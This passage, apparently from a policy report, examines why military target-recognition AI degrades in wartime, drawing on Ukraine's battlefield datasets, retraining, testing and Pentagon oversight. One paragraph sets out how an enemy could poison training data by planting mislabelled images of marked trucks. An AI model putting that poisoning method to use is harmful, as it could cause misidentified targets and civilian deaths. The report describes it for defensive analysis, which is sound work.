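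Handing a case over to a person works only if that person has time and knows something the model doesn't. A second look at the same blurred image may not help, so a useful handover includes the reason for the flag. Shaya's rule, which sends radar images to an analyst when the angle gap is too large, provides that reason without a novelty score. Software has to check the gap separately for each candidate vehicle, because a library can have complete coverage at 60° for most vehicles but no images at that angle for the one in the picture.

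Falling back means switching to a simpler procedure or a safe state. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety filter that can override an autonomous system's plan when it detects likely harm. They also want developers to set requirements for the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates at the start, because fallbacks and alerts affect the design of the whole system. Choosing the safe state is hard. A reconnaissance drone can usually turn back, but a robotaxi that stops on a ring road creates a new danger.

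A change in the whole stream of images calls for a different response than a single odd image does, and commanders can choose that response in advance. With the monitor above, they might decide that after a day with more than 150 flags, the software will keep displaying detections but stop recommending targets. If the monitor's error rates still hold, 150 flags a day means that about 13% of inputs are unfamiliar, well below the 60% at which the analysts are overwhelmed.

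## Does retraining on war data close the gap?

When a monitor's flags jump, operators learn that conditions have changed, but the recogniser is no better than it was the day before. Somebody has to retrain it. The cheapest way is to reuse the old pictures and count each one more or less heavily, depending on how common its kind has become. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. The weight of a picture x is

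w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

and training minimises the average of w(x) × loss instead of the plain average loss. Since p_old(x) × w(x) = p_new(x), each kind of picture then counts as much as it would have if developers had collected the whole set in the new conditions.

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 training pictures of tanks show one with a cage welded over its turret, but half the tanks at the front have cages. To match the front, each caged picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.001, or 500, and each of the others about 0.5. These weights are correct on average, but half of the training now depends on ten pictures. The usual way to measure this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 40, so the 10,000 old pictures are worth roughly 40 new ones. If most of the ten show the same tank beside the same barn,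 the model may learn to identify caged tanks by the barn.

If no training picture shows a cage, p_old(x) is zero for a picture of a caged tank and the weight is undefined. The program may not report an error, because it computes weights only for the pictures it has, and it will train on tanks without cages. Importance weighting also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. When the right answer has changed, as with the car out under curfew, even perfect weights reinforce the old one. Developers need new data in both cases.

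### Five million frames from the front

Ukraine has two platforms where companies can train models on data from the war. Avengers Labs comes from the team behind DELTA, the armed forces' shared digital map of the battlefield. Brave1 Dataroom runs on software from the American company Palantir, and the government announced it on 20 January 2026, as Hubina (2026) reported in *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*. The table combines three announcements by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence: *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* and *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

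| | Avengers Labs | Brave1 Dataroom |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA | Ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets |
| Targets | Tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, drones | Enemy drones, especially Shaheds |
| Users | Vetted Ukrainian companies and partner countries | More than 100 Ukrainian companies, after security checks |

On 24 August 2026, Britain signed an agreement on access to the Avengers data. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry is inviting proposals from up to a dozen companies, which can't download the data. Denmark followed with a letter of intent in November, Singsit (2026) reports in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*.

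The 5 million frames probably contain far fewer than 5 million independent examples. They come from tens of thousands of flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each supplied an average of 100 frames, and many of those would show the same vehicle in the same field. This is still much better than 5 million frames of continuous video, which would cover only 46 hours at 30 frames a second.

Training footage starts as video that drone crews stream into DELTA, where analysts log what they see. Volunteers and private companies do much of the labelling, following government rules that cover resolution, season and other details. According to CSIS, a drone manufacturer can then request footage that matches its drone's altitude and camera. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) adds that models are trained on government computers,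 and that only the finished model leaves, encrypted, to be installed on the drones.

The ministry's announcements don't give a retraining time for camera models. The closest available figure is for Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, and then updates every station remotely. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that updates to DELTA arrive in days instead of months, but those include ordinary software features as well as recognition models. Livingstone's report also mentions that Ukraine delays releasing the Avengers data to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The length of the delay is unstated and possibly secret, and it means that companies using the data train their models on older examples.

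### Claims and measurements

The ministry says that its detection system, trained on the Avengers data, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. It doesn't say how it counted the targets, what the range and weather were, or how many false alarms there were. The ministry was already giving the 70% figure by October 2025, according to The Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian Defence Ministry showcases DELTA system and AI platform Avengers*. The figure may be unchanged because nobody has measured again, or because the system needed constant retraining just to stay at 70% while the Russians changed their equipment. Staying at 70% in those conditions would be a real achievement, but it can't be seen from the figure alone.

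Other official numbers don't measure the effect of retraining. The ministry's 95% figure for one drone interception technology is the share of the process that is automated, not the share of drones brought down. The ministry also claims a significant gain in accuracy for the Dataroom but gives no figure. Breaking Defense's headline links training on battlefield data to drones that are several times as effective, but the CSIS study behind the article attributes the rise in hit rates to autonomous navigation. A drone that keeps flying at its target through jamming would hit more often even if its recognition model had never been retrained.

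Measuring what retraining adds requires running the old and new models on the same recent footage. The Avengers team could do this with its separate validation set, which CSIS says has no overlap with the training data and includes tanks in different colours, under anti-drone nets and hidden in bushes. The public evidence for retraining is better outside Ukraine's programme. The fine-tuned damage models in Mariupol improved on most measures, and the Maven models that had scored between 10% and 30% in Ukraine improved by an unpublished amount after retraining. The Avengers data very likely helps too, but how much of the lost accuracy it restores is unknown.

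### Bombers in a museum

An army that knows what it will attack can sometimes collect training pictures before the battle. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near four Russian air bases. Several of the bomber types at those bases date from Soviet times, and a museum in Poltava, Ukraine, has examples. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that Ukrainian teams studied the museum aircraft to find weak points, such as fuel tanks and the missile mounts under the wings, and that this material "likely" became training data for recognition software on the drones.

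The story is plausible but only partly confirmed. According to the National Security Journal, the security service said the drones combined AI algorithms with manual control. The journal also cites a report that the training set consisted of hundreds of museum images. That report credits military intelligence with the training, whereas CSIS writes about the security service. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) likewise attributes the museum detail to unnamed reports. CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-guided strike.

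The result of the raid doesn't settle whether retraining on war data closes the gap, because pilots were steering the drones by video over Russian mobile networks, towards large, stationary aircraft. Ukraine says the raid hit more than 40 aircraft, and open-source estimates cited by CEPA, an American policy institute, put the number destroyed or damaged at 22 or more. Either would be a good result for 117 drones.

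Old bombers are also an unusually easy case. Nobody builds the Tu-95 any more, so one in a museum has much the same shape as one on a runway, and a picture of it could stay useful for decades. The most likely difference would be something on top, such as the tyres that Russia had laid on bombers' wings since 2023. Museum pictures wouldn't show those, though the Ukrainians could have put tyres on the museum aircraft.

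### How quickly the data goes stale

Other data goes out of date within weeks. In early 2022 the Avengers team trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, to track Russian columns. Then the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the columns stopped coming, and those models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone video, in which objects appear at different sizes and angles.

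Developers can measure how quickly training data goes out of date by splitting the data by date. For example, they can train a model on data up to the end of March, then test it separately on data from April, May, June and so on. A random split hides the decline because it puts pictures from every month into both the training and test sets. If accuracy is 90% in the first month and falls by two percentage points a month, and users need at least 80%, the model is usable for six months.

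In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) recommend such tests for any AI-based cybersecurity system. They examined models that detect intrusions in network traffic and models that identify malicious software. Both kinds of data shifted over time, and the shift was easier to detect in some datasets than in others. The recency of the training data mattered as well as its quality. As a further check, they suggest the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a measurement in two periods. If 30% of last year's files are smaller than a megabyte and 55% of this year's are, the gap at that size is 25 percentage points. The test uses the largest gap at any size.

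Their most important conclusion for war is that the need for recent data limits how much data there is, and therefore how good the model can get. In a made-up example, a unit receives the same number of labelled pictures of a vehicle each month. With n months of pictures in the training set, the model loses 12/√n points of accuracy because it has too few pictures. It loses another 1 point for every month of the pictures' average age, or 4 points a month if the enemy changes his equipment quickly.

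| Months of data used | Points lost, slow change | Points lost, fast change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 27.5 |

When change is slow, training on about five months of data works best. When change is fast, the best choice is two months, but the resulting model is still worse than the best slow-change model. No training method can remove this disadvantage, and only more pictures per month would help.

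Malware is a reasonable comparison for camouflage, since in both cases an opponent makes many of the changes on purpose. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tests attacks on Android malware detectors as the gap between training and test dates grows. The rate at which those detectors decay can't be applied to tank detectors, because tanks take longer to modify than files. Ukraine could calculate a rate from its own dated footage, but it would only describe the average month, and a new paint scheme can reduce a detector's accuracy overnight by as much as it would normally fall in a year.

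### From Ukraine to a desert or the sea

A model can also become less accurate when it is used in a new place. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine's drones, told Breaking Defense that footage from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may not suit a low-flying attack drone, that the type of camera matters, and that some datasets are specific to one sector of the front. If data from one part of Ukraine doesn't always work in another, it may be of limited use to an army in a desert. The success rate of Maven's models fell by more than half between Afghanistan and the Philippines. In thermal images, a running engine stands out against snow, but sand at midday can be as hot as the vehicle, so the contrast disappears or reverses.

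Models trained on pictures of drones in flight should transfer better to other regions. A Shahed has the same outline over the Persian Gulf as over Kyiv, and the background is mostly sky. According to CEPA, more than 200 Ukrainians were helping countries in the Middle East defend against Iranian air attacks in March 2026. Somebody may therefore already know how well the models work there, but they haven't published it.

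The prospects are worse for a war at sea. The ministry's list of targets in the Avengers data doesn't include ships, which again leaves a model with no examples to learn from. Cameras are of little use underwater anyway. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation by a former Finnish naval officer, describes a model for sonar images that failed because the sensor data was poor, which more labels wouldn't have fixed. Britain is considering the Ukrainian data for target identification and decision support (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). The data could be very useful if British forces fight the Russian army on similar ground, but much less so elsewhere.

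### Substitutes for war data

Developers who can't get images from a war can make synthetic ones. A simulator can draw a tank with a cage, in snow, from any angle, and label it correctly and automatically. In the weighting formula, this makes p_old(x) greater than zero for things that nobody has photographed. But synthetic images differ from real ones in ways of their own. The radar networks that Rainey and colleagues trained on simulated images were less accurate on real ones, even from similar angles. When Guo and colleagues trained a network on images of damaged buildings spliced into intact streets, it mostly learned to recognise the splices.

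One remedy is to vary the simulation's lighting, dirt, noise and backgrounds at random, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range the model has trained on. This is not a complete fix, since Rainey's networks had already trained with heavy artificial noise. It also covers only the variations that programmers think of, and nobody at DARPA had anticipated somersaults. For decision models, the simulator has to imitate an opponent as well as a landscape. Vasankari found that a lack of realistic simulators and operational data makes it harder to put such models to real use.

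*Adaptation during use* needs no labels or simulator. Many networks rescale each internal signal by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its spread. Adaptation can recalculate both values from the latest pictures. Suppose a signal that responds to vehicles had an average of 10 and a spread of 2 in training, and smoke reduces these to 4 and 1. A truck in the smoke produces a signal of 5. With the training values, this becomes (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5, which looks like empty ground. With the recalculated values, it becomes (5 − 4)/1 = +1, and the truck is recognisable again.

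Recalculating the average works if smoke caused the change. If the average moved because the road is suddenly full of trucks, recalculating it makes a truck look ordinary and removes the evidence that the trucks are there. This may be one reason results vary so much. Recalculated averages were part of what improved Benson and Ecker's weaker damage model on new disasters, but the five other adaptation methods that Chen and colleagues tried gained less than a point at best. Some methods also retrain a network on its own confident answers. The Air Force's missile finder was 90% confident and mostly wrong, so these methods would have trained it on its own mistakes.

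Large pretrained models are the most popular substitute for new data, but their results in radar have been disappointing so far. SARATR-X, which Shaya tested, got only 17% right in new scenes. Such models work better as a starting point than as a replacement for new data, and Ukraine uses them that way. Most of its guidance software derives from free open-source models, which developers retrain on combat footage and keep small enough to run on a cheap chip. Vasankari proposes that armed forces build their own large models by *federated learning*, in which each country trains a copy on its own computers and shares only the changes to the model's parameters. Allies could then learn from each other's wars without sharing the video, provided they label things the same way.

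### What retraining costs

Labelling is the largest expense. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard said there is plenty of raw data but not enough that is clean and properly labelled, and that label quality matters far more than model quality. If each of the 5 million frames took 30 seconds to label, one person working full-time would need about 20 years. Software now does part of the work by suggesting labels to analysts, who may not notice what it has left out.

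However much work they do, analysts can label only the vehicles they have found. A truck camouflaged so well that both software and people missed it is either missing from the dataset or labeled as forest. Retraining therefore improves the model most against camouflage that software or people could already see through. The Ukrainians could label some of the missed vehicles by going back to old footage of a place once they learn, for example from a captured position, what was there.

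An enemy can also add pictures to the training data. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, lists public datasets collected from the web and open-source platforms among the weak points for such *data poisoning*. Ukrainian volunteers have searched Telegram for pictures of Russian vehicles, and Russia can post there too. If 500 of the 5 million frames showed army trucks with a white triangle on the roof and the label "civilian", a model could learn that the triangle means civilian. A test on pictures without triangles would not reveal this. The checks on companies that apply to Avengers Labs exclude those with Russian owners or businesses, which protects the data more from theft than from planted pictures.

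An enemy that steals a copy of the model can more easily design camouflage against it. Ukraine can't stop its drones from crashing behind Russian lines, so it encrypts the software on board. Keeping the training data on government computers limits the loss further, because Russia might recover one small model from a captured drone but not the footage used to train it.

Retraining can also make a model worse at conditions it used to handle, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A network uses the same internal numbers for summer and winter pictures, so if the new pictures all show snow, training adjusts those numbers for snow even if the model gets worse on grass. A model might go from 50% to 80% on snow while falling from 85% to 60% on grass, and a team that tests only on this month's footage would see only the 30-point gain. Mixing old pictures into the new training set reduces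 the damage. So does keeping separate models for separate conditions, as Ukraine does with its small specialised ones, but then somebody has to choose the right model, which is harder in mixed conditions such as half-melted snow.

Every update needs testing on both old and new conditions, and there may be only days to do it. Kreps warns that faster deployment also leaves soldiers less time to practise with a system degraded by jamming or deception. After a few weeks with a detector, a crew knows that it mistakes haystacks for tanks. The next version may have stopped doing that and started missing tanks beside haystacks. Kreps wants every AI recommendation to carry a record of the time, model version and threshold, so that investigators can work out which version made a mistake. An army could also give each update to a few crews first and compare their results with everyone else's, but the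 other crews would then fly for another week with a detector that misses the new cages.

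## What can a peacetime test say about war?

No peacetime test can establish how accurate a model will be in a war, because the answer depends partly on what the war changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that separates what developers can measure in advance from what they can't. It applies to any two settings, such as a spam filter's old and new users. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, it becomes

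error in war ≤ error in peace + D + λ

D measures how much the peacetime and wartime inputs differ. Two models from the same family disagree on some fraction of peacetime pictures and some fraction of wartime ones, and D is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair in the family. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of peacetime error and wartime error that any single model in the family can achieve.

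Suppose a tank detector is wrong on 5% of peacetime pictures and D is 30 percentage points. The best joint model is wrong on 1% in peace and 3% in war, so λ, their sum, is 4%. Whenever the detector and the joint model disagree, one of them is wrong, so in peace they disagree on at most 6% of pictures. Because D is 30 points, they disagree on at most 36% in war. The joint model is wrong on 3% of wartime pictures, so the detector is wrong on at most 39%.

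Before the war, developers know only the 5%. They need pictures from the war to estimate D, though not labels, as with the two-sample test described earlier. They need labeled pictures from the war to estimate λ. Ben-David and colleagues expect the correct labels to differ little between settings. That is reasonable for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but less so for a car out at two in the morning, which may need a different label under a curfew.

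In the earlier example where the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the pictures don't change, so D is zero. But a model that is wrong on 5% of the pictures before the swap is wrong on 95% after it. The two error rates add up to 100% for every model, so λ is 100% and the bound allows any error rate after the swap. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the more general point that even perfectly matched inputs may not be enough to keep errors low.

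The bound is more useful for explanation than for calculation. The full version includes an allowance for estimating D from a limited sample, and this allowance grows with the complexity of the family of models. With a complexity of one million, which is low for a modern network, and a million pictures from each setting, the allowance alone is over 2,000%.

Cioppa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from practice in damage mapping. They say it is impossible to predict performance on a new dataset, and advise agencies to accept a margin of error and perhaps use different methods in different places. "Impossible" is stronger than their evidence supports. They cite one paper on how fragile benchmark rankings are and another that found it hard to predict which vision method would do best in a new setting. But two damage models with equal scores on familiar disasters differed widely on new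 ones, so an agency would be unwise to rely on a forecast of how a model will perform.

### Finding where a model breaks

Developers can still test which changes a model tolerates. The simplest improvement is to hold back all the data from one region, season, sensor or event, instead of random pictures. They can then measure how well the model works after a change of that kind, as the tests on unseen disasters did. The result covers only the kinds of difference in the collection, so a team with data from ten peaceful countries can learn how accuracy varies between them, but not how it would change in a war.

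Testers can also change one condition in steps. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, the guidance for Pentagon evaluators, recommends plotting performance against the size of the change. Shaya's radar results at angle gaps of 15°, 30° and 45° are three points on such a curve. The guidance recommends choosing a model that tolerates larger changes, even if it does slightly worse on the original data. For example, one detector might score 96% in clear air and 61% in moderate smoke, and another 92% and 85%. The first would do better in an ordinary test in clear air, but an army that needs 80% in both conditions should choose the second.

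Changing one condition at a time identifies the cause of a failure but can miss failures that occur only when conditions combine. A detector may recognise a tank in snow by its side and a tank seen from above by its roof, but fail when the camera is overhead and snow covers the roof. Five conditions with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, which is usually too many to test, but sixteen well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings from different conditions once.

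Unlike weather, an enemy looks for a model's weak points, so testers also need a red team, a group that plays the enemy. It should be free to try anything a real opponent could, including the cardboard box that hid two Marines from DARPA's robot. The red team doesn't choose inputs at random, so its success rate doesn't estimate the model's error rate in the field. It is more useful to know which tricks worked and how much money and effort they took. A red team's failure to find problems is weak evidence that the model is safe. For example, the Go program KataGo looked unbeatable until researchers trained another program specifically to beat it.

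Test data also has to stay secret, and even reported scores gradually reveal information about it. If 1,000 developers submit random answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will score about 66% by luck, and an organiser who sees only that score may think the model has learned something. Cioppa and colleagues cite ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test and by 2024 had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

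Cioppa and colleagues recommend testing on "golden samples", which an independent body holds and never releases. But this means outsiders can't check the scores. In a sealed exam, developers freeze their systems beforehand and the organisers publish the tasks afterwards, so others can check the result but nobody can reuse the tasks. Cioppa and colleagues consider it most dangerous to buy software based on public benchmarks or the vendor's own figures, and say that most companies buying AI now do this.

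Finally, a high average can hide poor accuracy in the condition that matters. If a detector gets 98% of 950 clear-weather pictures right and 40% of 50 snowy ones, its overall accuracy is 95%. A commander needs the separate figures to work out that accuracy will be about 69% if half the days are snowy. The snow figure is rough, since with only 50 pictures the true rate could be from about 26% to 55%.

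### What a perfect record proves

Testers often report that a system never failed. If it had no failures in n trials, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from asking how high the failure rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, testers can put an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate, because a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. The HX-2 drone's 17 hits out of 17 in Germany are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 18%. (The interval given earlier went up to 20% because it left out 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.) To show that an air-defence system mistakes fewer than one in a million friendly aircraft for missiles, testers would need three million trials without an error. They could run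 that many only in a simulator, and the error rate there may differ from the rate in real use.

The limit also holds only for the conditions of the trials. If all 300 perfect trials took place on clear days, the failure rate in snow could still be anything up to 100%. If 40% of the days in the war are snowy, the overall failure rate could be as high as 41%. Supporting a 1% limit separately for each of the sixteen combinations above would take 4,800 trials. Retraining also produces a different model, so strictly speaking the count starts again with every update. A team that retrains weekly, as may be necessary in Ukraine's drone war, can't run 4,800 live trials each time.

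The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that nobody picks the inputs to cause a failure. An opponent does exactly that.

### Testing at the Pentagon

American policy requires much of this. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires realistic testing "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. The previous version used the word "ensure", and Paul Scharre, commenting for the think tank CNAS (2023), called the new wording softer. The new wording is also more accurate, since no number of trials can ensure how a weapon will perform in untested conditions. But "sufficient" doesn't specify a threshold, so two officials could read the same results and disagree about whether a weapon had passed.

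The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, but Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary can waive those reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Such a need is most likely at the start of a war, when the old test results are least reliable.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out detailed procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approved it in December 2024. The director's office, DOT&E, oversees tests of whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office sharply. He argued in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that redundant and non-essential work was slowing the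 delivery of weapons to soldiers.

Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth from two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, that describes a cut from 126 civilian posts to 30. The 126 are authorised posts, some of which were presumably vacant. The office also has fewer weapons programmes to oversee, 173 instead of 265, but that is still nearly six per civilian post, compared with about two before.

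Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more worried a year later. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that remaining staff had more work than they could handle and had to oversee some programmes outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months. They told GAO that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach soldiers.

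This evidence shows reduced oversight but doesn't yet show worse weapons. Much of it comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office, and GAO's published summary doesn't name a faulty weapon that got through. The service branches also still run their own tests. But outsiders now have less chance of learning about faulty weapons. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office removed all its public reports from its website. As of May 2026, the office also hadn't delivered an overdue report to Congress on the effects of the cuts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

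Some weapons may avoid this office altogether. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route for prototypes and quick fielding. According to the Warren letter, only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route were on the oversight list in February 2026. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

The office in charge of the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme is also short-staffed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that in February the office had filled three of its ten posts for this work. In April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete.

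### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. The United States still reviews new weapons under its own policy.

A central question for the lawyers is whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target. The answer for a rifle changes little from one country to another, but for a drone that recognises trucks it depends on error rates, which vary with the weather, the terrain and what civilians are driving. A lawyer with test results from summer in Germany can approve the drone for similar conditions but has no evidence of how it would classify a column of refugees in the snow. Article 36 also gives no rule for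 when a software update, such as retraining the model, turns an approved weapon into a new one.

### Field early or prove first?

The American government is pushing the military to adopt new technology faster. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to speed up their adoption of AI, Weaver reports (*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In November Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent (*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

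There is a serious case for using a system in war without further peacetime testing. If the missing terms of the bound can only be measured in the war, more peacetime testing soon stops helping, and people are harmed during the delay. If 100 attack drones a month get through a city's defences and a new interceptor would stop 40 of them, then over six more months of trials, 240 drones that it would have stopped get through.

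Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, adds that reliability tests suit software that recognises vehicles much better than software that makes plans, because a plan can fail despite being the best available or succeed despite faulty reasoning. He therefore proposes that commanders judge planning software and staff together, after every round of decisions, by whether they notice changes and adapt. He also warns that very reliable software can be the most dangerous, because people stop checking it.

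Pfaff compares this to predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison leaves out the harm a mistake can do. When a targeting system errs, it may kill civilians, and the army that made the mistake may not find out and so can't learn from it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want stricter validation for any system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. That would include software that recommends targets. They also see a danger in relying on combat as the test, because governments that can't otherwise find out how well their AI weapons work may look for a conflict to try them in.

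I think early fielding is easiest to defend where errors do little harm and are quickly visible. An interceptor that misses a Shahed over open country wastes a few thousand dollars, and its crew knows within seconds. When a system marks people as militants, its errors can kill and can go unnoticed, so the burden of proof should be on the army that wants to use it.

### Limits on use and repeated certification

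*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at CSET and New York University, proposes rules for decision-support systems after they enter service. All its recommendations concern people and procedures, not the software.

They want commanders to set conditions for using a system and to withdraw it when those conditions change, much as they already tighten or relax the rules for opening fire. A commander might let software recommend vehicles as targets in summer and stop at the first snowfall. This fits what tests can support, because the system would be permitted only in the conditions for which its test results hold. It requires monitoring during use so that someone notices when conditions have changed.

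Operators would have to qualify to use the system, with formal examinations if it helps decide whom to attack. Each unit would need certification that it can use the system as its commander intends. It would renew that certification often or continuously, and keep records of how well the system performs. An AI safety officer in the unit would advise operators and document incidents. Probasco and colleagues want armed forces to publish at least some of the incident reports so that other armies and civilian users can avoid the same mistakes.

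They also suggest changing how software words its forecasts. A forecast should read "Unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs" rather than "There is a 90% chance of an uprising", which sounds like knowledge of the future. The commander can then ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble the current one.

The proposals don't specify how low an error rate must be or how many checks a certificate requires. By the rule of three, a unit that checks 30 randomly chosen recommendations in a month and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate for that month was below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 checks with no errors, each by someone with time to establish the truth. The error rate could also change before the checks are finished, for example if the enemy repaints its trucks.
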